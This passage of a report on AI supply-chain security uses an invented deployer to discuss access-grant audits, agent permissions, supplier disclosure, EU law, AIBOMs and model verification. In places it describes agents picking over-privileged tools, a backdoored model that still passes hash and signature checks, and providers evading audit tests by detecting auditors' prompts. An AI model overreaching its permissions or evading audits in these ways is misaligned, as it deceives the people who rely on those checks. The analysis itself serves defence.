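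Grants 1 to 5 remain on A's side only, but they aren't necessarily wrong, because D has no console at M or C. A should match them by comparing its list of accounts and keys with the permissions that C and M have on file. Grant 4 uses the word "administers", and an administrator can usually create new permissions, so an export of the account's current permissions will understate what it could do later.

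Suppose T's console also listed an approval for an old trial of the assistant, but A said it had no token for it. A may have deleted the token without telling T, or a copy may remain in a backup. D can safely cancel the approval if A is right, and has more reason to cancel it if A is wrong. T's log will show whether anyone used the approval after the trial ended.

A credential without a matching permission is harder to resolve. It may have expired, or it may give access to something D forgot to list, such as a test copy of the customer database. D should ask the issuer to look it up before anyone deletes it, because deleting A's copy doesn't cancel any other copy.

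The two lists may also show the same grant with different scopes. A's manual might list the assistant's access to tickets as read-only, while T's console shows read and write access. D should record what T's console shows, because T enforces the permission. Matching the lists cannot find access rights that appear on neither, such as passwords that customers typed into tickets. D has to search the tickets for those, as the Drift thief did.

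### Granted, used and needed permissions

*SkillScope* (2026), which studies add-on instructions and code for agents, starts from Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a program should have only the privileges it needs to do its job. It adds that the privileges needed depend on the task, because the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. D's entry for "scope needed" should therefore name a task.

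Usage logs give D a third quantity, the permissions that a holder has used. Suppose R's log shows that the assistant opened 9,000 different customer records in the last 90 days, or 4.5% of the 200,000. The assistant needs only one record at a time, for as long as the ticket is open. It does not need standing access to the 9,000, since most of those customers have had their answer. But D cannot conclude that the other 191,000 records are unnecessary, since any of those customers may write in tomorrow. D could limit access to one record at a time only if R offered a permission for a single customer, and the logs do not show whether R does.

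Logs are more useful for deciding which kinds of action to allow than which individual records. If A's token for T has never edited a closed ticket, D has some reason to remove that right. But a log can be too short to include rare actions. An action that the assistant needs on average once every 30 days, at random, has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a 90-day log, and a task that happens every December will not appear in a log from the summer. The log must also record the action in question, and some systems log changes but not reads.

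The use of an access right doesn't prove that it's needed either. An agent may pick a powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and requests from a thief go into the same log as everyone else's. An earlier edition of the MCP rules, Model Context Protocol (2025), warns that requests made with a stolen token appear legitimate to the server that receives them. Harika writes that Drift's customers could see that the application had access but not how it was using that access.

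A log can justify a trial removal of a permission if the log covers at least one full cycle of the work, A cannot name a task that needs the permission, and D can restore it quickly. Recorded use alone is not enough reason to keep a permission. For rare but important actions, such as restoring deleted tickets after an accident, D can remove the standing permission and have a person grant it when needed.

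### Measurements of excess permissions

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from a public marketplace for calls to sensitive functions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites three measurements by others, including one of GitHub workflows, which are automatic jobs that run, for example, when a developer changes code.

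| Sample | Result | What the result compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2,562 MCP applications | 56% could make network calls, 48% system calls such as starting other programs, 24% file operations, 1% direct memory operations | Nothing; it counts abilities in the code |
| 11 agents in 544 scenarios | 6 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases | Used with needed |
| 447,000 GitHub workflows | 99.8% had more privileges than they needed | Granted with needed |
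| Accounts and programs in one vendor's analysis of several clouds | They used 1% of their permissions | Granted with used |

A web search tool has to make network calls, so the 56% reported by Li and colleagues measures how much damage a hijacked tool server could do, not how many servers have too much access. Their scanner skipped the libraries that the applications depend on, so it would miss any abilities those libraries provide. They found 1,837 sensitive calls in applications with ten or fewer GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, and suggest that less-reviewed applications take more risks, but the total also rises with the number of applications in the group.

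The agents' choice of tools is the most relevant result for D, because it is direct evidence that using a permission doesn't establish a need for it. It also suggests that D shouldn't rely on an agent to ignore powers it doesn't need. The 99.8% presumably counts a workflow with one unneeded permission the same as one with twenty, so it measures how common excess is but not how severe. The 1% may overstate the excess, since some of the unused 99% could be for emergencies. For connected applications like Drift, Harika reports only one case, in which the connection to Salesforce had access "far beyond chatbot needs". None of these results gives D a rate it could apply to its own grants.

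Simple counts also treat all excess alike. *Ajar* (2026), which tests defences for agents, assigns weights to unnecessary actions. A reversible action that affects only the user's own material, such as a read or a draft, has weight 1, and a reversible action that touches a third party has weight 3. An irreversible action has weight 9 if it affects only the user's side and 27 if it touches a third party or moves money. The score is:

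leakage = total weight of the unnecessary actions that the defence allows / total weight of all unnecessary actions tested

Suppose the assistant in the invented example tries to read an unrelated ticket (weight 1), permanently delete one of D's internal notes (9) and pay a refund to a stranger (27). A defence that stops only the refund scores 10/37, or 27%. One that stops only the other two actions scores 27/37, or 73%, which is worse even though it blocks more actions. D could use the same weights to decide which excess permissions to remove first, but it should give reading customer records a higher weight, because it cannot undo the disclosure of a record to a stranger.

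Letting users set the limits themselves may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Some wrote rules for what the agent could do, while others approved actions as they came up or used an automatic mode. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. They led to fewer prompts than approving each action, but didn't reliably save time. One difficulty is that no central authority checks whether an MCP tool's name and description fully describe its effects. Professional administrators might do better, but D should still test a rule by having the agent attempt something forbidden.

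### An identity for each agent

CoSAI's guidance, which its steering committee approved in March 2026, is meant to prevent agents from accumulating broad permissions under shared accounts. Under the guidance, every agent should have its own identity, separate from its users' identities, and preferably each running copy should too. The guidance distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it uses on someone else's behalf. In the invented example, an agent that issues refunds might have its own right to read the help pages, but could issue a refund only on behalf of an employee of D who is allowed to do so. Its token would name both the agent and the employee, so the payment system could check both and the log would record them.

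CoSAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to a task, and suggests tokens that last seconds to minutes for delegated rights. An agent that hands work to another must not pass on more access than it was acting with, and should preferably pass on less. Cancelling a delegation should cancel everything that depends on it. In the guidance's example, an invoice agent may make a payment only if the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. In D's record, all of these conditions would go under "scope held".

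The guidance also says an organisation should be able to tell from its logs which agents were active in a given period, what they were allowed to do at the time, and which agent and person were behind each action. D can tell what an agent was allowed to do in the past only if it keeps old versions of its grant records. If D overwrites the entry for grant 7 when it narrows the token, it cannot later work out what a thief could have done with the token the week before.

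Parts of the guidance are hard to reconcile. The introduction proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, but a later section recommends one that lasts for the agent's whole life. This probably means that each agent has a permanent entry in a register but uses temporary credentials. The first phase of adoption removes shared accounts, yet one of the suggested patterns has a group of cooperating agents share a service account. D would do better to avoid that pattern where it can, because the log might not show which agent acted.

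The recommendations are the judgement of security specialists from several large technology companies. CoSAI doesn't report any trial of whether following them reduces damage. The first phase is to register every agent, end account sharing and keep a log that nobody can alter. This is worthwhile for D anyway, since D needs the same information for its list of grants. The later phases depend on the suppliers. If R offers only one permission, to read all customer records, D cannot give the assistant a token for a single customer. CoSAI suggests putting a gateway, a program that checks each request, between an agent and the systems it uses. The gateway could pass on only requests about the customer whose ticket is open. But it would then hold the token for all 200,000 records, so D would have to list it as another holder.

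## Getting the information that only suppliers hold

In the invented example, D's consoles don't show who can read A's token store, how long M keeps ticket text, or when A switches to another model. D's contract is with A, so it has to ask A. A general question won't get these details, because A can truthfully answer "yes" to "Is our data secure?" even if a dozen engineers can open the token store.

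### Seven questions to ask

An answer is sufficient if D can record it in its list of components or access grants, or act on it. The table lists the questions D would ask A about the invented assistant. Most also apply to R and T.

| Question for A | Reason | Sufficient answer | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models do you use, in which versions, and who runs them? | D has to know whether a reported fault affects it | Name, exact version and host of each model | Enter a known unknown, and ask A to check named models on request |
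| Which other companies handle our data or can change software that does? | A break-in at any of them could reach D | Each company's name, task and share of the data | Look in the data-protection annex, and send A less data |
| How long do you and your suppliers keep our data, including logs and backups? | A thief can take only what still exists | A period for each copy, and whether anyone trains models on it | Assume that every copy still exists |
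| Which staff, yours or a supplier's, can open our data or administer your cloud account? | One stolen staff account may be enough | Roles, number of people, who approves access, and whether a log records it | Assume that every administrator can read everything |
| Where do you keep our tokens, and who or what can read them? | Anyone with a copy can usually act as A | The account, everyone and everything that can read the store, and any backups | Narrow the tokens, or cancel those D can do without |
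| Will you tell us before you change a model, a supplier or a permission? | D's records go out of date without warning | A list of such changes, a notice period and a contact | Read the release notes, and repeat the questions every quarter |
| How soon will you tell us about a suspected break-in? | D may need to cancel tokens within hours | A deadline counted from the first suspicion, and a list of the credentials at risk | Plan to cancel tokens at the first outside report |

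"Encrypted" is a common but insufficient answer to the question about tokens. A's application has to decrypt a token to use it, so encryption protects the token if someone steals a disk, but not if someone takes over the application. D should ask who can get the token in usable form, and whether one store holds the tokens for all of A's integrations. Drift's customers did not know the answer to the second question after Salesloft's first alert.

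D cannot ask about an update or a break-in it doesn't know about, so A has to send change and incident notices unprompted. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) recommends combining such notices with answers to customers' requests. It also suggests that suppliers tell customers about serious incidents they discover at other customers using the same component. Irregular's warning to OpenAI in July 2026 was roughly this kind of notice.

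Australia's official guidance on AI supply chains, first published in October 2025 with the support of agencies in seven other countries, recommends that buyers raise security with a vendor early, find out which vendors can access their data, and require an AIBOM. It also suggests contract terms on audit rights, where the vendor stores data, and whether it may train on that data. Its ten "key questions" mostly concern tampering with data and models, and none covers where a supplier keeps its customers' tokens. D could use the guidance to justify most of its questions to A, but would have to add the one about tokens.

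### Questions that the direct supplier cannot answer

A may not know how long M keeps ticket text or which of M's staff can read it. Schnurr compares two ways to pass on such information. Every supplier could report directly to the company at the end of the chain, or each could answer its own customer and question its own suppliers. He prefers the second because companies at opposite ends of a chain often don't know of each other. An agent may even choose an online service while running, which leaves no time to sign an agreement.

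Passing questions along existing contracts is practical, but if one company doesn't answer, no information arrives from the suppliers beyond it. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's advice to manufacturers, recommends a "flow-down" clause, which obliges the vendor to get the necessary information from its own suppliers. But A can promise only what M has agreed to. If M keeps text for 30 days, A cannot honestly promise D that every copy will be deleted within seven days. D should therefore ask A, before signing, which of its answers M's terms support.

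According to Schnurr, a company that uses a model through an API typically cannot access the model provider's logs. After a break-in at the invented company A, the logs of its model provider, M, might be the only independent record of what the assistant sent. A's contract with M therefore also needs to include a right to request these logs, because it will be too late to negotiate one after the break-in.

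### Six ways of getting answers

The cost of each method depends on the supplier and the amount of detail, so the table shows only the kind of cost and who bears it.

| Method | Cost | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A few hours of D's reading | Anything specific to D, such as who can read its tokens |
| Questionnaire | Staff time at both companies, repeated for every customer | Components nobody asked about, and whether the answers are true |
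| Contract clause | Lawyers' time, bargaining, and perhaps a higher price | Anything A does not know or cannot get from its suppliers |
| Certification | Mostly the supplier's money, and little of D's time | Anything outside the certificate's scope or changed since the assessment |
| Independent audit | The auditor's fee and a lot of A's staff time | Systems at M that A has no right to open, and later changes |
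| Duty to answer specific queries | An inventory that A has to keep up to date, then little for each query | Any component or danger D does not think to ask about |

Public documents are a good place to start because they save the supplier from answering the same question again. They should state which version of the system they describe. If A wrote its security page before changing its document index, D could spend its few hours studying the old system.

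Questionnaires often ask general questions about a supplier's security programme. Foley warns that the answers may not reveal an open-source model, labelling service or outside API inside the product. Questions like the seven above reduce this problem, but A's employee may still answer from memory or an old document.

Contract clauses make a wrong answer costly for the supplier. Foley recommends that vendors vouch for the accuracy of their records, announce important changes before they affect live systems, and allow an audit if inaccurate records contribute to a failure. This advice is sound for a buyer with enough bargaining power, though the firm earns money from drafting such contracts. A small deployer will probably have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. Even a generous contract compensates D only after the damage, and it cannot make customer records private again once a stranger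 has read them.

A certificate is useful mainly if its scope includes the part D is worried about. A genuine certificate for A's AI management procedures could contain no information about the account at C. D should ask for the statement of scope and the date of the assessment.

An independent auditor can inspect what D cannot, without A having to give D the underlying documents. In the invented example, an audit of everything A does would probably cost more than it is worth to one customer. An audit limited to the token store and the accounts that can read it would cost less and cover the part of A's system where a false answer could do the most harm. Several of A's customers could share the cost if the auditor examines the store they all depend on.

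If suppliers had a duty to answer specific queries, D could ask whether the assistant contains a particular version of the unpacking library and get an answer within an agreed time, without A handing over its full list. This works well after a researcher has published a flaw. It is much less useful for finding an unexpected danger, because D would need to suspect the library before asking about it.

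D could reasonably start with public documents and the seven questions, then put the notice periods and the duty to answer queries into the contract. It could reserve an audit for the tokens. D would still need to check the answers against technical evidence.

### Legal duties and their dates

Several EU laws make suppliers collect or share some of this information, but none of the duties in the table requires A to tell D where it keeps D's tokens.

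| Duty | Who has to do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Providers of general-purpose AI models give documentation to companies that build the models into AI systems | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | The provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers agree in writing on information, access and help | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
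| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the authorities | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Manufacturers draw up an SBOM | 11 December 2027 |

Article 53(1)(b) has applied the longest of these duties, since August 2025 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep the documentation up to date. In the invented example, M would have to give this documentation to A, which builds the model into an application, but not to D, which only uses the application. M can protect its trade secrets, and the duty does not apply to most open-source models.

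The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, size and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. A could use these to answer part of D's first question. The annex has no entry for M's subcontractors, the staff who can read customers' text, how long M keeps that text, or how M stores credentials.

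Article 25(4) is broader but covers only high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 25* includes the amendments of July 2026, which added AI models to the list of things suppliers provide. The written agreement must let the system's provider meet its obligations under the Act. Here too, the requirement benefits the provider and not every deployer. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

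Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for listed high-risk uses, sixteen months later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 25 is in the third. Until then, a buyer who wants an agreement of this kind has to negotiate it without relying on Article 25.

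An ordinary support assistant is probably not high-risk. But if D started using it to select job applicants, the change of purpose could make D the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25(2), A would then have to give D technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and provide targeted access for testing. A can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. D should check A's terms for such a sentence before using the assistant for a new purpose.

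The Cyber Resilience Act (text at EUR-Lex) applies to software and hardware products, whether or not they contain AI. It requires an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". In the invented example, an SBOM that met this minimum could name A's library for reading documents but omit the unpacking library it depends on.

The manufacturer also does not have to show the SBOM to customers. Under the Act, it must tell them where to find the SBOM only if it decides to share it, though a market surveillance authority can demand the SBOM with a reasoned request. The manufacturer must give customers a contact point for vulnerabilities and the end date of security support. The Act also may not cover A's assistant at all. It defines a product to include the remote processing that the product needs to work, so a service that runs only on A's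 servers may not qualify.

The reporting duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These deadlines are for reports to the authorities, so D should still agree on a separate deadline with A.

D should also check who carried out the assessment before it treats the CE mark that goes with the Act as independent evidence. Under one of the permitted procedures, the manufacturer declares on its sole responsibility that the product complies.

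Financial firms in the EU already keep a register of their technology suppliers under DORA, the regulation on digital resilience in finance. If D were a bank, it could use the register to work out whom to question, but it would still need its own record of what each supplier's credentials give access to.

### Requiring an inventory first and a shared AIBOM later

Buyers can also require disclosure where the law does not. Friedman and Leiserson propose that buyers first require suppliers to know what is in their own AI systems. A supplier would keep an inventory, mark what it doesn't know, and answer questions about risks, but would not have to share the inventory. The payment card industry already has a similar rule, which requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components but doesn't prescribe the inventory's form.

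Under this rule, a customer could ask the supplier to find out whether a newly reported danger affects the product and what to do about it. It could also ask about a particular component or source. Friedman and Leiserson compare the second request to a US requirement that government contractors certify they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. In their European example, a company worried about privacy asks for a statement, a certificate or an outside assessment that the training data meets its requirements, rather than a full list of the data.

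They see two main risks in stopping there. First, customers would depend on the supplier's own statement that its inventory exists and is good enough, and a vague requirement would give the supplier little reason to collect more. Contract law and penalties for false claims help only if the requirement is clear. Second, customers would have to send new questions whenever a threat emerged, instead of searching a list they already had. Morgan Lewis reports that in January 2026 the US government withdrew its general rule requiring software suppliers to attest to their own security, and let each agency decide according to risk.

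If an AIBOM became compulsory before there was agreement on its contents, each buyer would ask for something slightly different. Suppliers would have to rearrange the same facts for each customer, and customers would need special tools to read the results. Friedman and Leiserson expect that industry might then oppose the requirement altogether instead of helping to agree on a standard. But if experts work on a standard while no buyer asks for it, suppliers may dismiss the work as academic, and it could take years.

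The proposal is to do both on a fixed timetable, so that experience with the inventories shapes the standard. The sample text for legislators allows 540 days to settle the minimum contents and another 180 to put them into procurement rules, so new contracts would not have to include an AIBOM for about two years. The proposal hasn't been tested, but its order makes sense because a supplier can't share an inventory it doesn't have.

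D could put the first step into its next contract with A without waiting for a standard. Friedman and Leiserson's sample clause covers software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services. It does not mention credentials, so D should add every credential that A or its suppliers hold for D's systems. Once there is a shared AIBOM, any difference between it and the product could also be a breach of contract, which is much easier to prove than a failure to "maintain adequate records".

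### Objections to disclosure

Suppliers most readily object that the information is a trade secret, and regulators have taken this objection seriously. According to Morgan Lewis, the US Commerce Department first proposed that carmakers file a bill of materials for the systems that connect vehicles to outside networks. After comments about how sensitive this information was, the department required carmakers only to certify that they had examined their supply chain and to keep supporting documents for inspection on request.

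Article 25 of the AI Act expressly protects trade secrets for the duties in its second and third paragraphs, but not for the general duty in its fourth to agree on what information will be shared. Schnurr relies on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, for the principle that sharing under the fourth paragraph should not compromise trade secrets.

Foley proposes matching the way a supplier shares information to how sensitive it is. A supplier could publish general facts, share more sensitive ones with a customer under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive to an authority or a trusted outside reviewer. He also suggests escrow, in which a neutral party holds the information and releases it under agreed conditions. With an outside reviewer, D would learn that the model passed a review in March but might not learn which model it was. If somebody reported a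 flaw in June, D could not check whether the flaw affected it. The reviewer or the supplier must therefore stay available to answer later questions.

The duty to answer specific queries can also expose a supplier's secrets. A competitor posing as a customer could ask about a thousand libraries one by one and work out most of the ones the supplier uses. The supplier can reasonably limit the number of queries or ask for a reason. In return, it should answer quickly when the customer names a published flaw.

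The trade-secret objection is reasonable for training data and lineage, where companies compete. It is very weak for the storage of D's tokens, because A gains no obvious commercial advantage from hiding which of its employees can use them to reach D's customer records.

Another objection is that disclosure helps attackers. Schnurr acknowledges that they could exploit information about vulnerabilities and safeguards. An intruder who sees an outdated library on a public component list could work out which attack to try. But customers who see the same list would know to demand an update, and an intruder can often find the weakness without the list by trying the attack. It is therefore reasonable to share component lists with customers and to withhold details of a flaw until a fix exists.

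Details about credentials are more dangerous to share, but D doesn't need all of them. D needs to know that three of A's engineers and one program can read the token store. A can leave out the engineers' names, the store's network address and the tokens themselves without making D's assessment any worse.

The burden on small suppliers is a stronger objection. Suppose, in the invented example, that A has 300 customers and each sends its own yearly questionnaire that takes a day to answer. A would need 300 working days a year to answer them, which is more than a full-time employee works. Schnurr warns that broad or speculative requests could also delay the answers to legitimate ones. He suggests that the more a component influences the system's risks, the more customers may ask about it.

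Schnurr would limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would spare companies that do not know where their products end up, but a deployer's distant suppliers would have no legal duty to answer its requests for information. Apple and Microsoft, which could receive such requests, are among the companies that supported the series in which his paper appeared. The paper states that the views are his own, and contracting with an unknown supplier is difficult regardless of who supported the series.

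Standard questions would reduce the work considerably, because A could answer the seven questions once, update the answers after each change, and send most customers the same document. A simplified documentation form is also planned for small companies under the Cyber Resilience Act, which exempts them from fines if they miss the 24-hour deadline. A volunteer who publishes a free library has no contract with A and owes it no answers, so the work falls to A, which chose the library and earns money from the product. The Act likewise requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over components from others, including free ones.

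D's finished map is sensitive because it could save an intruder much of the time that the Salesloft intruder spent looking around. D should let only a few people open it, log who does, and give each supplier only the part that concerns it. D also needs a copy outside the systems the map describes, so that it can still reach the list of tokens it has to cancel if an intruder locks it out of its accounts.

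## Checking that the records are true and still hold

In the invented example, D now has A's component records, a matched list of access grants and A's answers to seven questions. D has only A's word for much of this, and even if A is honest, its information could be wrong or out of date. D can check some of it by calculation and some by experiment, but for the rest it has to decide whom to trust.

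### What a hash, a signature and an attestation establish

The embedding model is the easiest component to check because A has the file. D could want to know four different things about it.

| Question | Evidence | What D still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the record names? | Hash | Whoever supplied the hash in the record |
| Who vouches for it? | Signature | That nobody else has the signer's key |
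| Did publisher P make it as claimed? | Build attestation | Whoever observed the work, and the machine that did it |
| Is it safe? | None of the three | The tests, and the people who chose them |

To check the hash, A computes it again from its own copy of the file and compares the result with the record. But if A took the recorded hash from the same web page as the file, an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. Even if the file matched when A downloaded it in March, A's application may load a different file today, so the application should check the hash every time it loads the model.

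A signature makes a file harder to forge. P computes the signature from the file with a private key, and anyone with P's public key can check that the signature matches the file. An intruder at the download site could change the file and its hash but could not sign the new file as P without stealing P's private key. However, P may have signed the original file without examining it.

A build attestation is a signed statement of a build's inputs and outputs. For a model, it might list the hashes of the training data, the starting model and the finished weights.

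A model can have a matching hash, a genuine signature and an accurate attestation and still be dangerous. Suppose, in the invented example, that P trained its model on web pages that a saboteur had planted, and this left it with a backdoor. All three checks would still pass. The hash is still useful for safety because it ties test results to a particular file. If a laboratory publishes a test of a file with the same hash as A's copy, D knows that the result applies to A's copy.

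### Recording a training run

P could write a false attestation about its own work. *AIBoMGen* therefore proposes that a neutral party run the training, and describes a prototype platform for this.

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings.
2. The platform trains the model with its own program in an isolated container, and records the software in use.
3. It computes hashes of the inputs and of the outputs, which include the trained model, its scores and the logs.
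4. It puts these hashes into an attestation in the in-toto format, a format for signed records of each step in making software. It then creates an AIBOM that refers to the attestation, and signs both.
5. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare the hashes with their own files.

Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. They can therefore train models only for the tasks the prototype supports, such as sorting images into groups or predicting a number, so M could not have trained its language model there.

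Creating the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. That is 3% of the shortest run and 0.2% of the longest. These were tiny jobs on a single computer. Hashing a dataset of many terabytes would take longer, though probably still little time compared with the training.

The paper claims that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all files. It supports this by reasoning through kinds of attack, and does not report how many manipulations were tried or caught. The claim is plausible for changes made after signing, since any change to a file alters its hash. But the paper concedes that the platform would not detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format, and that an attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the record. Anyone who stole the platform's private key could sign anything, and because one key pair signs every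 record, a single theft would cast doubt on all of them.

Anyone who relies on such a record must also assume that the platform's operator is honest. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back the service. The record ends when training ends, so it cannot show that a provider later put the same model into use.

### Passing claims along a chain of components

The platform's record includes the hash of the starting model but not how that model was made. *TAIBOM* is mainly about linking a model to the data and programs used to make it. In its design, every dataset, program, settings file and set of weights has its own signed entry with a version and a hash, and each entry points to the entries it depends on. The entry for a running system leads back to its weights, and from there to the training data and the training program.

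Suppose somebody in the invented example finds planted pages in one of P's datasets. With such a chain, A could start from the dataset's entry and find every model that P trained on it, then every application that uses one of those models. A could trace a flaw in a training library the same way. If a dataset no longer matches its hash, everything built on it is also in doubt.

*TAIBOM* lists detecting poisoned data among its uses, but a hash reveals only changes made after the provider signed the dataset. Data poisoned before signing would still pass verification at every link. The paper acknowledges that "trusted" does not mean "secure". Its guarantees depend on honest dataset providers, honest signing authorities and uncompromised signing equipment. The evaluation compares the design's features with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards but includes no measurements, so the design's overhead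 and its success at catching tampering are unknown.

The design also lacks a way to withdraw a claim. If P's dataset turns out to be poisoned, its signature remains valid, and anyone who checks only the signature will still accept the data. D would need its own list of components it no longer accepts.

For very large datasets, the paper suggests signing only a sample of the blocks. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, a change to one block has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, and changes to 100 blocks chosen at random still have a 37% chance. An attacker who knows which blocks are in the sample can alter the others undetected.

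### A trial of automatic records

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* tested automatic record-keeping for research facilities that hold sensitive data. Its programs take an inventory before an analysis loads its model, while the analysis runs and after it ends. They compute hashes of the model, the container and the results, and look up each piece of software in two databases of known vulnerabilities.

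| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding faults of format in 25 AIBOM files | All found |
| Rebuilding the recorded software at four sites | 98.7% agreement, with identical containers at three sites |
| Matching software to known vulnerabilities in 17 workflows | 96.2% of the reported matches were correct, and the system found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities |
| Analyst's time for each check | 41 minutes instead of 110 |

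The system missed about one vulnerability in twelve, mostly because some software was not declared in any package list or had an ambiguous version number. The small differences between sites arose because some system libraries were downloaded from the internet during the run, and their versions had changed in the meantime. The study recommends identifying software by its hash instead of its name and version, and marking a record as only partly attested if it contains something nobody could identify.

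The perfect score for format faults is no evidence that the records were true. The validator printed in the article requires a list of hashes for each component, but it accepts any text as a hash and does not require a signature. In the invented example, A could make up a hash for the embedding model and still pass validation.

The recording programs run inside the same container as the analysis, so the design presumably depends on the analysis not interfering with them. *AIBoMGen* avoids this danger by banning outside code. The study describes its tests as controlled replays of typical work and leaves observing organisations in daily use to future research. It provides good evidence that such records can be made quickly, but much weaker evidence that they would withstand tampering by an attacker.

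### The AI Risk Scanning pilots

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* reports three pilots at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, in which researchers gradually abandoned descriptions for tests. In the first, they designed a very thorough AIBOM with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations, but found that complete documentation did not imply an understanding of security. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the form by hand did not scale.

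The second pilot applied the form to the laboratory's own language-model platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required facts that the publisher had not released. The researchers concluded that they should ask only for facts that somebody could verify, and link each question to a particular threat. They also proposed separate questions for developers and deployers, since a deployer cannot answer questions about training data. Each entry would show its source and how confident the reader could be in the entry, and "undisclosed by publisher" would be an acceptable answer.

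D could adopt this last idea at once. In the invented record for the embedding model, D might mark the hash as "computed by A, repeated in front of D" and the licence as "P's statement", so that readers know which entries to doubt first.

For the third pilot, the researchers built the AI Risk Scanning framework, which fills in much of the record by running tests. It has 41 fields, of which eight are mandatory. These include a hash for every file and a rule about which file formats a program may load. In a trial on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the framework blocked a file in a format that can run code when opened and another in which the researchers had altered a single byte.

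The researchers also tried to detect contaminated training data from the probabilities that the model gave to certain texts. The method scored 0.65 on contaminated material and 0.51 on a control, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of clean texts, it caught half of the contaminated ones. But it also flagged 27% of the control texts, when the figure should have been close to 5% if there was nothing to find. The test used only 30 items, which is probably too few. The researchers treat such results as a reason to look more closely, not as certification.

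The two blocked files are clearer evidence, but two cases that the researchers chose cannot establish a detection rate. The protection also works only if the list of correct hashes is genuine and nobody loads a model by another route. The framework covers a model's own files and behaviour but not tools, document indexes or agents, so D could not use it to check A's token store.

### Models without a file to hash

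In the invented example, A has no file of M's language model to check, so it can judge the model only by its answers.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models usually gave only their family and developer, not their size or version. They also found that a hidden instruction from the provider could usually make a model identify itself as another company's.

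Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a reference copy of the model. Both give varying answers because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor has to find out whether the two sets of answers vary in the same way. The test scores each pair of answers to a prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same character, and combines the average scores:

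distance = score within the reference set + score within the interface's set − 2 × score between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two interface answers at 14, and a reference answer and an interface answer at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two new sets and counts how often the distance is at least 6. If that happens in, say, fewer than 1% of the shuffles, the interface is probably not serving the reference model unaltered.

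With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. A flag doesn't prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose interfaces all passed the audit. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

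Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could evade such a test. It could recognise an auditor's standard prompts and send only those to the correct model. It could also send a fraction of all requests to a cheaper model, and the smaller the fraction, the harder the substitution is to detect.

### Later tests of served models

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 interfaces from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Its main method, fingerprinting, compares an interface's answers to selected prompts with a database of known models. Eleven interfaces (46%) failed, and another three gave answers unusually far from those of the official model. The team also tested its methods on six of its own interfaces, where it knew which model was answering. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged a genuine interface in 3% of decisions and missed 5% of substitutions,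 while Gao's test missed 19%.

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 honest interfaces would be expected to fail, so most of the 11 failures are probably real. The 46% failure rate cannot be applied to M, because the team chose resellers that conceal where they get their models. But any buyer should know that an interface can serve the right model and still behave very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% at Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had limited how much reasoning the model could do.

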